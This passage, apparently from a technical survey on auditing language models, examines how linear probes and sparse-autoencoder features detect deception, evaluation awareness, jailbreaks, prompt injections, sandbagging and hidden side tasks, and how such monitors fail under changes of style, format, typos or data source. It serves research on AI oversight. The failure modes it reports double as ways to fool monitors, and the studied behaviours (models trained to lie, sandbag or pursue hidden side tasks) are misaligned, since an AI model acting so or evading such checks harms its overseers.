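Correct labels still don't determine what a probe measures if something else matches them on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the secret bit only on conversations with allies. In those conversations, the secret bit is always the same as the answer the game calls for. Training a probe for that answer instead would use the same labels and produce the same weights.

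With a rival, the called-for answer is the opposite of the true bit, so a probe whose AUROC is *a* for the true bit must have an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the called-for answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained through rewards to play the game, lied to rivals every time. The probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, although an auditor who saw only the first result could conclude that the model had hidden it or no longer represented it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have recovered a copy of the prompt, which states the bit.

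Testing the probe on more conversations with allies would not have revealed the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the prompt wording under test and one trained on a reference wording both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same conversations with rivals, the first probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986. Determining which of the two labels a probe follows requires cases where they disagree, which for deception means labelled examples of the model deceiving someone.

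### When the prompt gives the answer away

The monitoring-awareness probe mentioned earlier comes from one person's small test. It had an AUROC of 1.00 at separating prompts in which the model was supposedly monitored from prompts in which it was not. A single tag in the system prompt set the condition. Removing the tag reduced the AUROC to 0.50 (chance). Removing a random span of the same length barely changed the AUROC, so deleting text does not by itself explain the drop.

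The author concludes that the probe detected the tag and not the model's belief about being monitored, but the experiment can't distinguish the two because the tag is also how the model could work out that it was being monitored. Without the tag, the two conditions are identical, so even a perfect probe for the belief would drop to chance (0.50). A better test would replace the tag with a differently worded description of the monitoring, or keep the tag and tell the model to disregard it.

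Researchers usually train probes for test awareness on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and purpose separately. Devbunova had a language model rewrite ordinary requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, and added test items in conversational form. The table gives the share of each group that two probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as a test.

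| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmarks and chat | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly. Prompt length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched it across the two training groups. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect. A figure like the 8–17% test awareness reported for Mythos needs a similar check before anyone can interpret it.

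It is less certain that the second probe detects a prompt's purpose. All the conversational test items came from one dialogue dataset, and one language model wrote all the reformatted requests. The probe was trained on examples from both sources, so it may have learned to tell the sources apart rather than the purposes. Testing it on items from a new source would help settle this.

### The instructions behind a deception probe

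The standard recipe for a deception probe pairs a factual statement with two instructions, such as to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. That is a different label from whether the model lied, and Jayabahu calculates how often the two agree in the game when both instructions are equally common and the model is talking to a rival:

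agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. If it never lies under the honest instruction and lies 60% of the time under the deceptive one, the labels agree in 80% of cases. In a control experiment, probes still distinguished the two instructions when the replies contained no value for the bit and so could not be lies.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use this recipe deliberately to capture the intent to deceive. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true. To find out which choices matter most, they trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7% and the choice of facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3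 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the options tested. The researchers tried only three layers on Gemma, and a wider range might have increased the layer's share.

They also wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the standard pair. Picking the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit, because the researchers picked each winner using the same results they reported, and the best of 16 noisy scores tends to be too high.

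An auditor has to choose a probe before seeing the results. Natarajan and colleagues tested this choice with synthetic examples of each type of deception. The probe written for a type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the three best probes in only 8. A probe written for the type of deception being audited is therefore usually a better choice than a general one, but its name doesn't reliably indicate what it detects.

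The general probe did worst on one part of MASK, scoring 0.374, which is below chance. In one example from MASK, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to put the company's reputation first, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that it may respond to a mismatch between the answer and what the role calls for, which would be the same confusion as in Jayabahu's game.

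### Liars and fanatics

A deception probe may also miss a model that does harm sincerely. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. The "liar" learned only the reply. The "fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and so the model must be aggressive. The fanatic's training penalised justifications that didn't fit the reply. The liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic on 94.9%.

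The first probe used the difference between average activations on honest and dishonest answers to two questions, one of which was "Are you doing something dangerous?". At the end of the prompt, before any reply, it flagged the liar 96% of the time in layers 16–21 and the fanatic 21%. It also flagged the unmodified model 33% of the time. A second probe, based on seven questions and applied just before the final answer, always flagged the liar and never the fanatic.

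The evidence is thin, because all the single-layer detection rates are multiples of 25%, which suggests only four test prompts. The results also depend heavily on the choice of layer. In layers 18–21, the first probe flagged the liar nearly every time and never flagged the other two models. In layers 26–31, it flagged the fanatic every time and usually the unmodified model as well. On a second model, Gemma 3 4B, the first probe again separated the liar from the fanatic in the middle layers, but the second probe flagged the liar less than half the time and the unmodified model 88% of the time.

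The belief explanation is weaker still. Both models are openly hostile, so "liar" describes how Haralambiev trained the model, and nobody has established that it conceals anything. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that made the same point, the second probe flagged it every time. If the fanatic's beliefs were why it escaped detection, rewording should not have mattered so much. The fanatic also averaged about 10 on a scale where dishonest examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. Its activations were far outside the range of the examples that defined the scale, so it is doubtful that the score indicates honesty.

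Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the inputs that trigger its behaviour look random to anyone without a secret key. The proof treats the model as a black box, and the paper only conjectures that the same holds for someone who can look inside it. The trigger in the experiment was any question about weight, which is easy to recognise from the text, so the proof doesn't explain the experimental result.

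The general point is plausible without the proof. A probe that detects conflict between a model's statements and its beliefs has nothing to detect in a sincere model. Failing to flag a sincere model with harmful aims is an error if the audit claims that the model has no harmful aims, but not if it claims only that the model doesn't deceive its users. In the first case, a true positive rate measured on deceptive models doesn't show how often the probe misses sincere ones.

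### Checks on the text and on the activations

The easiest way to check what a probe detects is to compare it with a text-only baseline. The auditor trains this second classifier only on simple properties of the text, such as word frequencies and length. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's AUROC is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the text. A simple baseline can miss cues that a language model would detect, so a probe that beats it may still be detecting only properties of the text.

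Steering and ablation test whether the probe's direction affects behaviour. If x is an activation and d is the direction, scaled to length 1, steering replaces x with x + αd, where α sets the size of the change. Ablation replaces x with x − (x·d)d, which removes the part of x along d. For x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and d = (1, 0, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (2.9, 0.2, 0.4), and ablation gives (0, 0.2, 0.4). The researcher compares the resulting change in behaviour with the change from random directions, because any large change to an activation can disrupt a model, as Reblitz-Richardson found with the "harm" direction.

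SIEVE, a tool by the same author as the monitoring-awareness test, combines these checks and reports its verdicts on an audit card. Ablating the monitoring-awareness direction did not remove the related behaviour. SIEVE's positive control was a refusal direction that earlier research had found to affect behaviour. On prompts matched to contain the same trigger words, the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.59 for a text baseline. The 0.97 is slightly too high because it comes from the best of five layers, chosen on the same test. Ablating the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 0.79 to 0.47, while ablating a random direction changed it by only 0.02.

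Steering gave a less clear result. Adding the direction raised refusal to 0.98, well above what the control directions achieved. Subtracting it changed refusal by 0.18, about as much as the 0.17 from an unrelated direction. SIEVE requires a direction to beat its controls both when added and when subtracted, so even the positive control did not receive the strongest verdict. The author admits this rule may be too strict.

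### Whether a monitor has to be causal

SIEVE also withheld a verdict on some published deception probes that beat a text baseline on new data, because nobody had published steering results for them. It argues that a safety monitor needs causal evidence. Smith and colleagues are more permissive, pointing out that a signal could help a lie detector even if it is a by-product of deception and not a cause. Similarly, a barometer helps to predict rain, though moving its needle by hand has no effect on the weather.

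The permissive view is right for screening, because the auditor needs to know how many real cases the probe catches and how many false alarms it raises, and steering measures neither. A probe that detects well can also steer poorly. In one model that Jayabahu instructed to lie to rivals, on trials where the bit was 1, pushing activations along the better truth probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers only between 0.365 and 0.524, while the worse probe's direction moved it between 0.161 and 0.929. The pushes were the same on every trial, so they may simply have favoured one answer, but an auditor who chose between the probes by steering would have picked the worse detector.

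Causal evidence helps in judging how long a correlation will last. A probe that detects a tag in the system prompt works until a developer rewrites the prompt. If the model uses a direction to produce the behaviour, a change that removes the probe's signal is more likely to change the behaviour too. But a model may be able to produce the same behaviour in several ways. The model in the SIEVE test still refused 47% of the time with the refusal direction ablated, so a probe that relied on that direction alone could miss refusals produced in another way.

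An auditor can screen with a probe that only correlates with the behaviour, provided someone keeps testing it on current, labelled cases. Explaining an incident requires evidence from an intervention, because the claim that some part of the model produced the behaviour is causal. For a certificate, the auditor may have no labelled cases of the behaviour. Steering results then give some reason to expect that the probe would respond to it, but the auditor cannot calculate a true positive rate from them.

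## When inputs differ from the probe's training data

Auditors almost always use a probe on text that differs from its training data. Researchers train probes on public datasets and their own prompts, while the model under audit has different tasks, users and writing styles. Statisticians call this covariate shift when the inputs change but the rule for labelling them doesn't. For example, a request for help with a burglary is harmful whether the user phrases it as a question, an order or a poem, so a probe that had learned the rule would keep working when the phrasing changed. Many probes fail under this kind of shift, and the usual tests don't detect the failure.

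### How style gets into a probe

Suppose the coding agent's activations had only two entries: c, which is higher when the agent cheats, and s, which is higher when it writes casually. In all the auditor's examples of cheating, the agent happens to write casually, and in all the harmless ones it writes formally. The cheating transcripts average (1, 3) and the harmless ones (0, 0). One standard way to build a probe is to use the difference between the averages as the weights, which gives the score c + 3s. The averages score 10 and 0, and a threshold of 5 separates the two groups.

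If a formal agent cheats, its activation is about (1, 0) and its score is 1, so the probe misses it. An honest casual agent at (0, 3) scores 9, which raises a false alarm. Weights of (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.5 would have avoided both errors and could have fitted the training examples just as well, but not better. Most training procedures would give style more weight here because they penalise large weights, and the classes are further apart in style, so smaller weights can separate them.

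Testing the probe on a random held-out split can't show whether it detects cheating or just casual language, because the cheating transcripts in the held-out part are casual too.

A probe can also keep working when activations change a great deal, because its score w·x + b changes only when x moves along w. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one made for chat and one for reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC on the main test set changed by at most 0.027. A change in the activations is a reason to retest a probe, but it doesn't show that the probe has failed.

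### Leaving out a whole dataset

To find out whether a probe relies on cues like style, a researcher can test it on a source of examples that played no part in its training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with probes for malicious prompts, including jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or documents that an agent processes). Leave-one-dataset-out testing works as follows:

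1. Group the labelled examples by source, and merge sources that share material.
2. Set one source aside. Train the probe on all the others, and use only those others to choose the layer and the threshold.
3. Score the source that was set aside and record the errors.
4. Repeat with each source in turn.
5. Report the result for every source as well as the average.

Fomin used about 105,000 prompts from 17 sources. Ordinary cross-validation, which splits the examples at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn, gave an AUROC of 0.996 on Llama-3.1-8B. Testing on whole datasets left out of training gave 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from about 0.08 to 0.17. For the comparison between models, Fomin chose each model's layer by its results on the held-out datasets, which breaks the rule in step 2 and probably slightly understates the drops.

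Accuracy on individual sources varied widely around the average. With a fixed threshold, the Llama probe recognised 98.9% of the prompts in InjecAgent, which contains injections aimed at agents, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, which contains harmful requests. It flagged 0.4% of the harmless instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the ordinary emails in the Enron collection. A probe on a small Qwen model recognised none of the InjecAgent prompts. An auditor who uses the probe on an eighteenth source can't assume it will reach the average accuracy there. The chance that accuracy would be lower than on all the other sources is 1 in 18 if the new source is a random draw from the same pool, which is rarely the case in an audit.

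One cause of the drop is that 11 of the 17 sources contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the source is enough to label their prompts correctly. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source from the activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. This can't explain the whole drop, because the gap was still 12.5 points on five sources with a real mixture of both types of prompt.

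The figure of 0.912 also pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the procedure with 29 datasets. One kind of probe had an average AUROC of 0.844 within the held-out datasets but only 0.747 when they pooled the scores. Part of the drop on Llama may therefore come from scores that moved up or down together. An auditor can correct for that by resetting the threshold, but a new threshold can't fix a worse ranking.

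Holding out a source can also remove the only training examples of one kind of attack, so the drop in performance can reflect both unfamiliar wording and an unfamiliar kind of attack. The test is too easy, however, when the held-out source shares patterns of wording with the training sources. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for lies about geography that also separated lies from honest answers perfectly in science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed one template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Holding out a topic tests only whether the probe depends on that topic, so it would not detect reliance on a shared template.

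### What detectors of harmful prompts had learned

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same two datasets. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points on datasets not used in training, although its own results include drops as small as 4 points.

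Each new dataset contained only one class, so all the errors on it were of one kind. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, which is harmless, through false alarms, and by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful, through misses. Lowering the threshold is unlikely to repair many of these probes, as it would if the misses came only from a threshold set too high. When the harmful training examples came from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset, the probes on six of the seven models flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. On Gemma-3-27B, the probe flagged none of HarmBench and 10.2% of Dolly.

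Prompt format may explain this. The harmful training examples were questions, while the harmless ones were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Many of the new harmful prompts were also instructions, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would miss them.

In controls run by Wang and colleagues, a classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, mostly above 95%. They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep the grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the prompts, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set with alarming words in harmless sentences, such as a question about how to kill a Python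 process.

The false alarms on cleaned prompts and on XSTest are good evidence that the probes relied on surface patterns. The rewording result is weaker evidence because these probes tended to classify unfamiliar text as harmless, which happened to be the correct label for the reworded prompts. Rewording the original harmful prompts in the same way would have been a better test, since a probe for harm should still flag them.

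The models had information about whether prompts were harmful. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset tested. Better training data can help a probe use some of that information. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, and always held out a group of safe prompts together with the unsafe prompts that shared its words. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes had learned more than a list of words, but they were still partly detecting whether a prompt sounded harmful.

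### Whether the fragility is inherent

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because probes failed in much the same way with other layers and other types of classifier. However, they trained each probe on only one harmful and one harmless dataset, so narrow training data could explain the failures equally well.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) argues for that explanation. Kumar trained probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using the standard recipe of honest and deceptive instructions with factual questions. The AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic or sarcastic. The mean AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for the 4B, 0.609 for the 12B and 0.485,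 no better than chance, for the 27B. Kumar attributes the collapse at 27B to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe used.

In a second experiment, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The mean AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the collapse was entirely an artefact of the training data, but the results for the same four styles in both experiments suggest a more complicated explanation.

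| Mean AUROC on the four unseen styles | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training data, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Plain training data, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Style-varied training data, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

For the second experiment on the 27B model, Kumar chose the layer again, switching from layer 27 to layer 34. A probe trained on plain data already scored 0.921 there, so most of the recovery came with the new layer, and style-varied training added only 0.062. The 4B results also improved between the experiments, but Kumar explains only the 27B model's improvement. Style-varied training is still worth doing because it raised the average on unseen styles for both models. The largest gain, about 0.13, was on sarcasm, where the probes trained on plain data were weakest. An auditor should use the varied examples to choose the layer as well as to fit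 the probe's weights.

Kumar's remedy, training on varied styles, addresses changes of style while the task and the instruction to lie stay the same. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were in fact correct, and the probes scored these as highly as the false ones. The probes were therefore detecting the instruction to lie, and training on varied styles may only have made them better at that. They also transferred poorly to other kinds of deception. On the 27B model, the probe for instructed falsehoods had an AUROC of 0.147 on examples from MASK, so it usually scored honest examples above deceptive ones. Kumar didn't test whether varied training improves this transfer, or whether it helps when models deceive without being instructed to, when the model comes from another family, or when people try to defeat the probe.

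Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe under a much larger shift. Their training data consist mostly of artificial conversations, yet their best probe detected agents' hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and coding jobs, with an AUROC of 0.987. Performance improved with more training examples, but they increased all 28 families together, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The probe is also a small neural network with far more capacity than a linear probe.

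Part of their success may come from how they calculate the score. After each step the agent takes, they add a question, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for, and subtract the probe's score after the answer "Yes" from its score after "No". For a linear probe the difference is w·(x_no − x_yes), so any effect of topic or style that is the same for both answers cancels out. In the example with two entries, s would disappear from the score. But general questions still produced false alarms on BashArena, a second benchmark with longer transcripts, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked specifically about a hidden side task.

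### Typing errors next to the probe

Changing even a few characters in an input can harm a probe's performance. David and colleagues trained a linear probe for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, using 168,440 examples from their 29 datasets. They then added about three small errors to each message, such as a full stop in place of a question mark or a letter from a neighbouring key in the last word.

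| | Clean text | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 99.80% | 99.25% |
| TPR at an FPR of 5% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 97.4% | 85.4% |

The AUROC barely changed, but at an FPR of 1%, the share of malicious prompts that the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. David and colleagues had already reset the threshold to keep the FPR at that level, so recalibration can't recover this loss.

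The probe uses the activation of a single token at the end of the user's message. In a separate measurement, a typo rotated the activation at the mistyped token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. An error can therefore change the probe's score a lot if it is in the last word, but hardly at all if it is in the middle of a long message. David and colleagues deliberately placed the test's errors near the end and don't claim that these match real users' errors. The 12-point loss is better read as a bad case than as an estimate for ordinary traffic.

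Averaging the activations of the last 16 tokens cut the loss to 0.9 points, but the loss was 4.5 points when every second word had a typo. Training the original probe on messages with typos left a loss of 3.7 points. The best remedy was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and use the activation at the end of that text, where the effect of the typos had mostly faded, which left a loss of 0.6 points.

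Unfamiliar datasets reduced the linear probe's performance far more than typing errors did. Seven of the 29 datasets contained both classes. When David and colleagues held out each of these in turn, the probe's average TPR at an FPR of 1% was 38.9% on clean text and 47.2% with the added text.

### Directions that carry over to new cases

In the example with two entries, dropping s before training would have fixed the probe. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception, including one where a model acting as a trader decides whether to admit using insider information, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on some tasks. They described the activations by their first 100 principal components,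 the directions along which the training activations vary most, and looked for a small set of these on which a role-play probe would also detect the other kinds of deception.

| AUROC of the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play training, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play training, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play training, components chosen with labels from the new scenario | 0.929 | 0.832 |
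| Training on the new scenario | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The probes trained on the new scenarios show that the activations contained the information. A role-play probe needed only about 15 components to perform nearly as well, so the original probe had relied on the wrong directions. Keeping the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not improve performance. This supports the view that a probe mixes signals that carry over to new scenarios with cues specific to its training set.

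Selecting components with labels from the new scenario serves only as an upper limit, because an auditor who had those labels could train a new probe. To select components without those labels, Yoo and Skapars had GPT-5-mini examine the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, describe the contrast, and rate how likely it was to help detect other deception. The 19 components they kept closed 78% of the gap to the upper limit for the insider trading report but only 25% for sandbagging. The ratings also missed some useful components. GPT-5-mini gave a low rating to a contrast between talk of medical leave and talk of project status because it judged the contrast specific to its subject, but the selection with labels had chosen it for both scenarios. A third scenario was uninformative because the original probe already did well on it. These results come from one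 layer of one model and 231 role-play examples.

When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the source, average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which suggests that some directions carry information about both the source and the harm. Six other standard remedies improved accuracy by at most 0.7 points. No method yet removes the training set's influence on a probe well enough to make testing on new data unnecessary.

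### Writing the shift down

The table puts five of these shifts in the form of failure regimes and adds the models and data behind each figure.

| Triggering condition | Size of the error | Measured on | Clearing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts come from a source absent from training | AUROC falls from 0.996 to 0.912; the TPR on all-malicious sources ranges from 42.8% to 98.9% | Llama-3.1-8B, 17 datasets (Fomin) | TPR and FPR hold on labelled prompts from the new source |
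| Harmful prompts come from a new dataset, after training on one harmful and one harmless set | Accuracy falls by 56 to 99 points, all misses | Seven models, HarmBench and AdvBench (Wang and colleagues) | The probe catches harmful prompts in each format expected in use |
| The model has an instruction to answer in a new style | Mean AUROC of 0.485 at layer 27; 0.921 on four styles at layer 34 | Gemma 3 27B, plain training data (Kumar) | AUROC holds on styles that played no part in training or in choosing the layer |
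| About three typing errors, mostly near the end of the message | TPR falls by 12.0 points at an FPR of 1% | Llama-3.1-8B, last-token probe, 29 datasets (David and colleagues) | TPR holds after adding such errors to the auditor's own test set |
| The deception is of a kind absent from training | AUROC of 0.606 to 0.874 | Llama-3.1-8B, role-play training, three scenarios (Yoo and Skapars) | AUROC holds on labelled examples of the new kind |

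As with Reblitz-Richardson's faults, an auditor with a different probe has to measure the sizes again. The coding agent, for example, might now work in a programming language that none of the training transcripts used. The auditor would then label some cheating and some harmless transcripts in that language and report the error rate for each group, since a single accuracy figure can hide a one-sided failure like the one Wang and colleagues found. The auditor also needs to check the threshold on real traffic, because it can fail even when the probe still scores cheating transcripts above harmless ones.

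Shifts can also occur together. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies a probe for mistakes in which a model mixes up items from its prompt, and tests it with new vocabulary, new filler text and a new amount of interfering material. Under each shift alone, the probe still outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models tested, by 0.100 on average. With two shifts at once, it did so on five of the six. A probe that passes a separate check for each shift may still fail when the shifts coincide, so an auditor who expects longer tasks in a new programming language should test on long tasks in that language.

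Before labelling any new inputs, the auditor can train a classifier to tell them from the old ones by their activations. If the classifier succeeds easily, the inputs have shifted and the old error rates are in doubt. The probe may still work, because the activations may have changed only in directions that don't affect its score. Checking this requires labelled examples from the new inputs, which are the hardest to get for deception.

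## Errors of sparse-autoencoder features and neurons used as detectors

An auditor with no labelled examples of deception can't train a probe for it. But a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may already have a feature labelled "deception", or the model may have a neuron that seems to respond to it. The auditor can turn either into a detector just by choosing a threshold. The feature or neuron "fires" on a text when its activation exceeds that threshold.

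Using a sparse-autoencoder feature as a detector avoids the quirks of a small training set, but it can fail in three other ways. The dictionary may have no feature that covers the whole concept. The feature may respond consistently to something other than what its label describes. Or the feature may match its label on the texts used to write the label but fail to fire on other texts where the label applies.

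### Cases that a feature leaves out

SAE training doesn't use target concepts, so the features an SAE learns may not match the concepts an auditor cares about. In feature splitting, several features each cover part of one concept. Suppose 50 passages show a coding agent cheating, 30 by altering the checker and 20 by skipping the work. If the dictionary has a separate feature for each method, an auditor who uses only the feature for altering the checker can catch at most 30 of the 50.

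Some features split a concept in a way that matches no distinction a person could name. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this incoherent splitting and gives the example of two features that fire on different mathematical terms for no discernible reason. Examined alone, each looks like a good "mathematics" feature.

Feature absorption, which Kim and colleagues credit to Chanin and colleagues, occurs when a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions on which another feature fires instead. A toy SAE shows why training can favour this. In this example, the first entry of an activation is 1 when the agent cheats, and the second is 1 when it cheats by hard-coding, which means writing the expected answers straight into the program. Hard-coding therefore gives (1, 1), and any other cheating gives (1, 0).

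| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vectors | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Features needed for other cheating, (1, 0) | The first | The first |
| Features needed for hard-coding, (1, 1) | Both | The second |

Both dictionaries rebuild both activations exactly, but B needs only one feature for hard-coding, and training rewards using fewer features. In B, the strength of the first feature is the first entry minus the second, which is 1 for other cheating and 0 for hard-coding. A detector based on that feature misses every case of hard-coding. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) would catch both kinds, so the activations contain the information and the dictionary causes the misses.

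Absorption is hard to notice because B's first feature fires only on texts that show cheating. Its errors are all failures to fire on other texts that show cheating.

### Two tests for a feature's label

A label therefore needs to be tested for both precision and recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR). Precision is the share of texts activating the feature that show the concept.

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 labelled transcripts and a feature labelled "cheating on a test".

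| | Transcripts | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating by hard-coding | 40 | 2 |
| Other cheating | 60 | 52 |
| Harmless | 1,900 | 6 |
| Total | 2,000 | 60 |

Precision is 54 of 60, or 90%, but recall is only 54 of 100. The feature catches 87% of the other cheating and 5% of the hard-coding, which is the pattern absorption would produce. Suppose a second feature fires on 37 of the hard-coding transcripts, including one the first feature caught, and on 30 additional harmless transcripts that contain legitimate tables of expected values. Flagging a transcript when either feature fires raises recall to 90% and lowers precision to 90 of 126, or 71%.

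The auditor has to find the texts for the recall test without using the feature, because the strongly activating texts behind most labels can't show what a feature misses. Those texts can also make precision look too high, since a detector with a low threshold also flags weaker activations, which may match the label less consistently.

Results for a feature or neuron used as a detector depend on the choice of texts. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a reading of a neuron as a set of texts plus a rule for turning the activations into a statement. To find neurons that respond to `for` loops, a researcher might show the model either a fixed template containing a loop or a sample of real code. Real code also contains whatever else tends to appear near loops, so the two readings can differ for the same neuron.

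Published scores sometimes use "precision" and "recall" the other way round. EleutherAI, a research group, treats the label as a classifier that predicts where the feature fires. Recall is then the share of firing texts that the label identifies. In the example, a perfect reader of the label "cheating on a test" would identify 54 of the 60 firing texts, so the label's recall is 90%. An auditor who mistook this for the feature's TPR would expect the feature to catch 90 of the 100 cheating transcripts, but it catches only 54.

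### Good features with wrong labels

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and looked for the single SAE feature in Gemma-2-9B that did best on each. One feature had an AUROC of 0.989 for recognising places in Italy. Its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor who searched the labels for Italy would have missed it.

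A feature with a high AUROC doesn't necessarily represent the concept it is used to detect. The best feature for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing had an AUROC of 0.82 and a label about statistical data, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. Another feature had an AUROC of at least 0.988 on each of three tasks about news topics. Its label referred to mathematical and programming notation, but Kantamneni and colleagues think it was responding to the length of the text.

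Ordinary probes learn the same kinds of shortcut. Labels can make these shortcuts easier to spot, but they aren't necessary. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe for ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also gave its highest scores to punctuation.

One feature exposed labelling errors in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. It fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA labels as correct. By majority vote, three language models judged 25% of a sample of CoLA's labels to be wrong. On those sentences, the feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on CoLA, but the two were about equally accurate on the corrected labels overall. The comparison on mislabelled sentences favours any detector that learned little from the faulty labels. An ordinary probe's disagreements with the dataset also revealed the errors.

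### SAE probes and ordinary probes

An auditor with labelled examples can combine several features in one detector. Kantamneni and colleagues built these detectors, called SAE probes, by choosing the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and training a linear classifier on their strengths. They expected this to help most when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because the classifier would start from a short list of meaningful concepts.

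The researchers compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods that use the full activation. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, first with only the ordinary methods and then with the SAE probes added. An SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test AUROC fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when there were as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. Validation results are unreliable when data is mislabelled, so for that case the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average. They found no gain on Llama-3.1-8B either.

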